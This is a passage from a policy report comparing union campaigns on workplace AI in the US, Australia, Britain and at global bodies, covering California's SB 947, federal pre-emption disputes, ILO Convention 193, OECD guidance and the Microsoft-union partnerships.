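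At its convention in June 2026, the federation turned the principles into a campaign. The AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026) demands that private and public employers bargain over both the development and deployment of AI, and calls for worker-centred legislation in every state. It also demands economic policies that let workers share in the gains from technology, but gives no formula for doing so. The ACTU is a little more specific, since it wants clauses that raise pay as output rises.

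### What unions have won in contracts

Two contracts from 2023 show what bargaining can achieve for unions with enough power. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, struck for 118 days before settling with the film and television studios. Under the contract, a studio could make and use a digital replica of an actor only if the actor consented after receiving a reasonably specific description of the intended use. If the replica did work that the actor would otherwise have done in person, the studio had to pay the actor for the days that work would have taken. A studio that wanted to use a wholly synthetic performer in place of a human one had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

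The Culinary Workers Union in Las Vegas settled with the big casino companies just before a strike deadline. Its members got advance notice of technology that would affect jobs, training for any new jobs it created, and severance pay and health cover if they lost their jobs because of it. The union also won a right to bargain over tools that track workers' location. The casinos could still automate jobs, but doing so would cost them more.

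Studios cannot easily replace famous actors, and a strike would have hit the casinos days before a Formula 1 race. Most unions have much less leverage, which is one reason the AFL-CIO also wants legislation.

### "No Robo Bosses" in California

California's "No Robo Bosses" bill began in 2025 as SB 7. According to AGORA's *California SB 7* (2025), it would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline, fire or "deactivate" workers (cut them off from a platform), and from using such a system to collect worker data for undisclosed purposes. Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Crowell's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* reports that he objected to its "unfocused" notice requirements.

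Senator Jerry McNerney brought the idea back in February 2026 as SB 947. Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026) explains that the new bill dropped the duty to notify workers before deploying a system, which Newsom had called too burdensome. Employers would have to notify workers only after using a system against them. This was probably the biggest concession, because a union that hears about a system before it is deployed can still try to change it.

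The legislature then weakened the bill further, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. Early versions would have let workers sue for damages and get a copy of the last 12 months of data used in the decision. Under the final law, only the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can bring a case, and employees get only a description of their data. Lawmakers also replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed "deactivation", which probably excludes many gig workers.

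Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written for employers shortly before he signed, explains how it works. An employer of any size may not discipline or fire someone based solely on an automated system's output. An employer that relies primarily on that output must have a human corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. If the evidence does not support the output, the employer may not act on the output. The employee must receive a written notice that gives a human contact and explains the right to a description of the data.

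The penalty is $500 per violation, which is very little for a large company, but the Labor Commissioner can also seek reinstatement. The word "primarily" could let an employer say that a productivity score was only one of several reasons for firing someone, which the employee would find hard to disprove. The main safeguards cover only discipline and dismissal, while the TUC's bill would also cover hiring, pay and shifts.

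A collective agreement may explicitly waive the law if the agreement sets specified wages and working conditions and protects workers from certain kinds of AI oversight. A strong union could therefore replace the statutory rules with better terms.

Unions won seven of the nine AI bills they were pushing in California that year, as Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports. Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists the laws it won, including:

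- SB 951, which gives workers more information about layoffs caused by AI;
- AB 1331, which bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms;
- AB 1883, which bans employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect their neural data;
- AB 1979, which keeps licensed professionals, rather than AI, in charge of clinical decisions.

AB 1883 appears to go further than the TUC's bill, which would allow emotion recognition where it could not harm the worker. Johnson talked to Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente. Her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy.

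Newsom's political ambitions may have helped the bills. Johnson expects him to run for president, and union leaders had said that the bills would affect their support for him. Other governors may be harder to persuade. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, calls the laws some of the strongest in the country, but also some of the only ones. The AFL-CIO wants more states to pass such laws and is working towards this through a task force of its state federations, co-chaired by the leaders of the California and Massachusetts federations.

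### What it wants from Congress

The AFL-CIO's main federal demand is the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, which long predates its AI campaign. The bill would penalise employers that retaliate against union supporters and would send a first contract to binding arbitration if the union and employer could not agree. An arbitration panel could then impose terms on AI over the employer's objections, but only where workers had already formed a union. The House passed versions of the bill in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate did not.

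In May 2026 the AFL-CIO and its Technology Institute joined a letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI legislation, according to *40 Organizations* (2026). The institute then worked with the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank close to the unions, and two other groups on a series of policy briefs. EPI's November brief, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, supports the PRO Act and argues that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs and need unions to win the protections they identify.

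*A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, an earlier Economic Policy Institute brief dated 21 October, deals with people who have already lost their jobs. It recommends five changes to unemployment insurance: higher and longer benefits, wider and more uniform eligibility, employer incentives that do not work against claimants, delivery designed around workers, and better data. The incentives matter because American employers usually pay more unemployment tax when their former staff claim benefits, which gives them a reason to contest claims.

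EPI is wary of a separate scheme for people displaced by AI. Deciding who qualifies would be difficult when a company cuts staff because of both AI and weak sales. The scheme could also lapse if Congress failed to renew it, as happened with Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped people who lost jobs to foreign trade. In its June resolution, the AFL-CIO says political obstruction has deprived nearly 200,000 workers of that help. Better general support for people who lose their jobs would avoid both problems, but it would cost more and would also cover people whose jobs had nothing to do with AI.

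Hertel-Fernandez wants unions to run a reformed system of jobless benefits and retraining, so that people who lose their jobs come into contact with a union. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* argues for bargaining across whole sectors, which the TUC also wants. Sector-wide bargaining would address the main weakness of American bargaining more directly, since a contract could cover firms where no union had yet organised.

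### Whether states may regulate at all

California's gains would have little effect if the federal government overrode them. Pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, normally depends on a statute or rules made under one. The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are pre-empted where they conflict with federal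 regulation.

The administration argues that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and could cause the country to lose its lead in AI. Employers similarly complain about accumulating rules. CDF Labor Law notes that SB 947 comes on top of California's rules against discrimination by automated tools, which took effect in October 2025. Newsom accepted part of this argument when he vetoed SB 7.

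Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, rejects what she calls a "false choice" between competitiveness and workers' rights. When Newsom signed the California bills, she contrasted them with the "self-regulation" that the Trump administration had praised the day before. Differing state rules are a burden for companies that operate in many states. But Congress has not passed a law specifically on AI at work, so for now, removing the state rules would leave workers with general employment law and whatever their unions could negotiate.

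Colorado weakened its 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on it. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the act. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notices. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements.

In June 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the leading developers would have faced audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names labour unions among the critics and reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

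The two also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state rules for firms that deploy AI. SB 947 would probably survive because it binds employers as users of AI systems, although an employer that built its own tool might argue that it was a developer. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws.

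Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state AI laws to continue, possibly alongside a federal standard. President Trump could still veto a bill that protected stricter state laws, and his task force can keep suing states.

### Frontier AI and data centres

The October 2025 principles, the press release that launched them and the June 2026 resolution take no position on frontier models as a class, and none proposes a licensing regime that would require developers to get a regulator's permission before releasing a powerful model. The AFL-CIO does want developers to test AI before and during use, and to face heavy financial penalties when it causes harm.

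Some union leaders use much stronger language. In the launch press release, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California federation, said unregulated AI posed "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". Randi Weingarten, president of the AFL-CIO-affiliated American Federation of Teachers, has said that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity are no longer science fiction, according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. Her union also trains teachers in AI with money and help from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AFL-CIO has its own partnership with Microsoft.

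The affiliates disagree over how fast the industry should grow. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes how data centres have kept electricians, plumbers and carpenters in work while other private construction has shrunk. One electricians' local in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of apprentices. The building trades have signed a partnership with OpenAI and lobbied against moratoriums on data centres, even though about seven in ten Americans oppose having one built nearby. At the June convention, the Massachusetts federation's president, Chrissy Lynch, also rejected a moratorium and argued that companies could build data centres responsibly (Axios, *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, 2026).

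This split makes it awkward for the AFL-CIO to demand anything that might slow the industry. It does not fully explain why the federation has not asked for models to be licensed, because licensing would not stop anyone from building a data centre. In August an official of the Virginia local wrote in the *New York Times* that the public should support data centres if it wanted to keep using streaming and chatbots. The president of the office workers' union replied in the *Guardian* that labour should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible.

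## The ITUC, TUAC and proposals that moved between countries

Liz Shuler is president of both TUAC and the AFL-CIO, and TUAC reports that she opened its December 2025 meeting with the OECD's leaders. The ITUC is the broader of the two global bodies. AlgorithmWatch's *New study highlights crucial role of trade unions for algorithmic transparency*, a summary of research done for the ITUC, listed it as having 332 national affiliates representing 200 million workers. Neither body can force a government or an employer to do anything.

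The ITUC runs campaigns and coordinates the workers' delegates at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. An ILO convention is a treaty, so it binds the countries that ratify it. TUAC advises the OECD, whose AI standards are only recommendations.

### The ITUC and the platform-work convention

Scoop's *AI Action Summit* sets out three demands the ITUC made at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Workers and unions must help decide how AI is introduced and used at work. Nobody may use AI to undermine fundamental rights, including the right to organise. Algorithms must not replace human oversight of decisions about jobs, pay and conditions.

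Signing an AI Implementation Agreement would satisfy the first demand, but the wording is so loose that an employer could claim to have met it just by consulting. It is probably vague because the ITUC represents unions in more than 160 countries and territories with very different bargaining laws.

It was more specific about platform work, meaning jobs such as food delivery that people get through an app or website, and wanted a binding ILO convention to cover it. Unions held a worldwide day of action on AI and algorithmic management on 28 April 2025, and within weeks won agreement that there should be global rules for platform work, according to Hazards' *Don't let technology be the boss of you* (2025). The ILO's annual conference adopted Convention 193 in June 2026. Amanda Brown, the TUC's representative on the ILO's governing body, was the vice-chair of the committee on platform work.

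The convention is the most concrete result the global bodies have achieved on technology at work. IndustriALL is the global federation of manufacturing, mining and energy unions, and its *How unions are shaping the future of work* calls the convention a precedent for regulating algorithmic management. That seems reasonable, because platforms were among the first companies to let software assign work and cut workers off from the platform. But the convention is about platform work, so it won't help a nurse or a bank clerk whose manager uses similar software.

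Governments also have to ratify it and change their laws. The United States has ratified very few ILO conventions. The TUC accuses the Trump administration of threatening the ILO by withholding $200 million in membership fees while trying to get its nominee appointed deputy director-general.

The ITUC also uses publicity. In its 2026 report on companies that it says undermine democracy, it added OpenAI, the investment firm Apollo and the French conglomerate Bolloré to a list that already included Meta, Amazon and Tesla. Syndicalisme Hebdo's *La CSI désigne les entreprises qui menacent la démocratie* (2026) summarises the general charge that these companies are hostile to democracy at work and interfere in democratic life outside it. The ITUC thinks they used to influence governments from outside and now seem to want political power for themselves.

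Being on the list has no legal consequences, and American unions such as the building trades and the teachers still work with OpenAI.

### TUAC and the OECD

TUAC has asked for stronger rights than the ITUC's three demands would guarantee. In June 2025 it called for "legally binding obligations" on employers to hold meaningful dialogue with unions about AI (*Trade unions call for worker-focused economic reform at OECD Ministerial Council Meeting*). It cited OECD research that found 90% of US firms use algorithmic management tools.

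By October 2026 TUAC's position had hardened, at least for Latin America and the Caribbean. TUAC (2026) describes a statement in which its affiliates there asked governments to require collective bargaining before AI systems are introduced at work. The timing matches the ACTU's plan, but the statement would not require the two sides to reach an agreement. The affiliates also want governments to ban the use of AI against unions. In November 2026 LabourStart's *Artificial Intelligence, Workers and Unions*, a running list of labour news, linked to a Computer Weekly report of such use, which said that Amazon tracks union activity with an AI "risk" system.

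The Latin American statement rests on an argument largely absent from the Australian, British and American campaigns. Nearly half of the region's workers are in informal jobs, outside the protection of labour law, and the jobs most exposed to automation are formal ones. If AI removes formal jobs, more people will end up in work where no union can bargain for them. TUAC therefore wants the OECD to work with unions to regularly review how many jobs each country is losing and creating and how many workers have collective agreements.

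Most of TUAC's late-2026 work is about bargaining. Its general secretary, Veronica Nilsson, wrote an article on the subject in October with PierPaolo Bombardieri, who leads the Italian union confederation UIL. They compare AI with mechanisation and electrification, when workers also had to organise to get their share. In November TUAC told an OECD meeting that data annotation workers, who label the material used to train AI, face obstacles to organising (TUAC's *Technology and digital policy*). That is about as close as TUAC's recent work comes to the developers of frontier AI. None of the ten items listed on the same page since June 2025 has a headline about the dangers of the most capable models or anything like the ACTU's licensing regime.

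The OECD's AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, include protection for labour rights at every stage of making and using AI, as TUAC points out. They also call for social dialogue, or talks between unions, employers and governments, so that workers get a fair transition. Unions, business and academia all had members on the expert group that prepared the original text, so unions can claim some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. UNI Global Union, the global federation for service workers, welcomed the principles and said that governments now had to turn them into concrete action, which TUAC was still asking for in October 2026.

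The OECD's guidance for companies on responsible AI, published in February 2026, was a clearer test of TUAC's influence, and TUAC did not get what it wanted. It had supported the project from the start, but according to its *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, the final text does not mention the risks that AI poses at work. The guidance recommends informing and consulting workers but gives them no part in decisions about reducing risks, and it leaves out collective bargaining. TUAC called it "little more than a collection of broadly available information".

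The OECD has been more useful to unions as a source of evidence. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. This is better evidence than the case studies that the Australian debate has relied on. It also counters the common objection that consultation must reduce productivity, though only three firms took part. But the experiment tested consultation, while Aloisi and De Stefano, like TUAC, want bargaining. They argue that workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence over it.

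### Microsoft's two agreements

At an OECD event in June 2025, TUAC (2025) gave two examples of how unions can shape AI. In Norway, high union membership allows collective agreements to require worker representation when firms adopt AI. Few countries could quickly copy this arrangement. The second example, the AFL-CIO's partnership with Microsoft, is much easier for another union federation to copy, and the ACTU signed a very similar agreement seven months later.

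Microsoft (2023) announced the American partnership jointly with the AFL-CIO on 11 December 2023 and gave it three goals: sharing information about AI with union leaders and workers, bringing workers' views into AI development, and helping to shape public policy on skills. Microsoft lists the three priorities of the ACTU's January 2026 Framework Agreement in the same order and in much the same words.

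| | AFL-CIO, December 2023 | ACTU, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Sessions led by Microsoft's experts, online material, and workshops for particular jobs until 2026 | Sessions led by Microsoft's experts, and training for union leaders and staff developed with the ACTU Institute |
| Say in design | Summits where workers and union leaders meet Microsoft's developers | Regular ways for workers to give their views, and pilots in priority sectors |
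| Public policy | Joint support for apprenticeships and for funding technical education | A search for shared interests in AI policy, and more retraining |
| Union rights | A neutrality framework for organising by AFL-CIO unions | A memorandum recognising Microsoft employees' right to union representation, and the rights of workplace delegates |
| Creative work | No commitment | A pledge to respect the rights of creative and media workers |
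| Legal force | Not stated for the AI commitments | None; the parties consult in good faith over disputes |

The biggest difference is in union rights. American employers may legally campaign against a union while their staff are deciding whether to join one, and many do, so an employer's promise to stay neutral is very valuable to an American union. Microsoft had already made one to the Communications Workers of America for video game staff, and the 2023 deal offered a framework for other AFL-CIO unions. It also committed both sides to negotiating collective agreements that support workers through rapid technological change. Some of that has since happened. Allwork.Space's *Union Bargaining Tables Are Writing America’s Workplace AI Rules* counts Microsoft among the employers where agreements with workers are turning vague promises about AI into rules, including on human oversight.

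Australian law already protects the right to join a union and gives workplace delegates certain rights, so the memorandum probably changed less there. It still had some value as a precedent. ACTU's *Australian Unions and Microsoft sign agreement on Workers’ Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says no other major technology company in Australia had made such commitments, and calls on other large employers to follow. The ACTU also gained training materials that workers get through their unions, which gives people a reason to join.

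Microsoft gained a friendlier reception for its products. Steven Miller, who runs the company in Australia and New Zealand, said of workers that "they're the ones who are going to be driving adoption", according to The Age's *Unions Achieve Significant Win in AI Rollout with Microsoft Agreement* (2026). Microsoft also gained an ally on public policy in both countries, although the unions want some laws that a software company might not.

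The obvious criticism is that neither agreement binds the employers who buy the software. The ACTU's 38 affiliated unions represent about 1.8 million workers, according to Information Age's *Microsoft strikes AI deal with Australian unions*, and very few of them work for Microsoft. A bank that uses Microsoft's tools to replace its call centre staff wouldn't breach either agreement, because it isn't a party to them.

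*Australian unions strike deal with Microsoft to oversee AI transformation* (2026), from WSWS, a socialist site hostile to the ACTU's leadership, goes further. It objects that the agreement is not binding and sets no limit on job cuts, and accuses the ACTU of helping to legitimise the replacement of workers. Both objections to the agreement's text are correct, but the accusation about motive is unfair because the ACTU was demanding enforceable agreements at the same time.

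Miller replied that the flexibility was deliberate, because "something overly rigid risks becoming redundant" when the technology moves this fast. That is a fair reason to leave technical details out of a contract, but a poor one for avoiding a binding promise on, say, notice or retraining, which would not go out of date with the next model.

Shuler gave a better defence of the American partnership. According to SHRM, the American association of human resources managers, she called it "a co-creation process" in which unions help to shape AI while companies are still designing it. A change to the software could then reach every workplace that uses it, including those with no union. (At the same event, Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, said he could not promise that AI would not displace some jobs.) Neither Microsoft announcement gives an example of a product that changed because of workers'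 advice, although the American partnership was two years old by January 2026.

There may also be an indirect effect on employers. Menon (2026), in *Microsoft's ACTU Agreement Raises the Bar for Workplace AI Rollouts*, tells people who sell to Australian companies to expect more scrutiny of how AI tools are introduced. Workers with union training on AI should be better at asking awkward questions, but they would still need a way to make the employer act on the answers. In August 2025, The Age reports, the Commonwealth Bank reversed 45 redundancies in its contact centres after the Finance Sector Union confronted it and showed that the bank was hiring for similar jobs offshore.

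Aloisi and De Stefano make this point in legal terms. They want the EU to keep employers responsible for the software they buy, so that a manager cannot blame the vendor when a system treats staff badly. An agreement with the vendor could exist alongside such a rule but could not replace it.

The TUC does not mention a partnership of this kind in its account of its AI work to its 2026 Congress. Its one example there of dealing with a technology company is adversarial. The TUC and the Communication Workers Union brought together online safety campaigners to hold TikTok to account for making more than 400 workers redundant.

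### Who borrowed from whom

The Microsoft agreements are the best evidence that a union proposal moved from one country to another, though Microsoft may well have been the one that carried it. Microsoft's announcement of the Australian deal presents it as part of global work that includes the AFL-CIO partnership, while the ACTU's release does not mention the AFL-CIO. The ACTU may have known the American terms and asked for them, but the near-identical goals look more like Microsoft reusing a template.

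Two other links are on record. The TUC's 2025 strategy cites the AFL-CIO's partnership with the National Science Foundation as a model for Britain. TUAC also promoted the AFL-CIO's Microsoft deal to OECD governments and employers, though this is weaker evidence of borrowing than it seems because the same person was president of both organisations. All three links involve voluntary partnerships that began in the United States. None shows a federation adopting another's proposed law.

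Much of the legal common ground comes from shared sources instead. The TUC's bill takes its definition of AI from the OECD and much of its wording from EU law. The ITUC, TUAC and the AFL-CIO all demand that employers not use AI to obstruct organising. That demand rests on freedom of association, a right the ILO protected long before employers had AI. Convention 193 could become another common source if governments ratify it.

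The EU's planned Quality Jobs Act could do the same. The European Commission hoped to propose it in early December 2026, with a chapter on algorithmic management. Aloisi and De Stefano explain that the EU's existing laws on platform work, AI and data protection leave gaps for people in conventional jobs. They want the new law to require risk assessments and independent human review. Both ideas are in the TUC's 2024 draft, but European law already had versions of them, so they may not have come from the TUC.

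The TUC and the AFL-CIO both ask for human review, but the demand may have different origins. The TUC's explanatory notes tie its high-risk test to the data protection rule on automated decisions, so the European source is documented. The AFL-CIO's principles have no comparable notes, and the idea that a person should check a machine's decision before someone is fired is obvious enough to occur to people independently.

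Unions can also copy proposals without citing them, so a lack of citations does not prove that two unions had the same idea separately. Public Services International, the global federation of public service unions, runs a free online Digital Bargaining Hub that covers eight themes and 28 sub-themes, according to Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining*. A union negotiator can take a clause from the hub without crediting anyone. However, AlgorithmWatch reports that the study for the ITUC found that unions had not fully used the chance to exchange strategies, which suggests that they copied less than they could have.

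Similar slogans are weak evidence that unions borrowed ideas from other countries. The AFL-CIO has a Workers First Initiative, and in 2026 the Australian Services Union asked a parliamentary committee for a "worker-first" approach to AI. Microsoft and the AFL-CIO promised "worker-centered technology" in 2023, and the TUC's Welsh arm titled a report *Worker-centred technology*. No document shows that either phrase spread from one country to another.

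The Australian union had its own reasons for its demands and hardly needed to take them from an American slogan. *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout* (McNamara, 2026) reports that 51.3% of members in the union's 2026 survey expected AI to change their job significantly within three years, up from 39.9% a year earlier, while the figure for consultation specifically about AI was only 33.2%.
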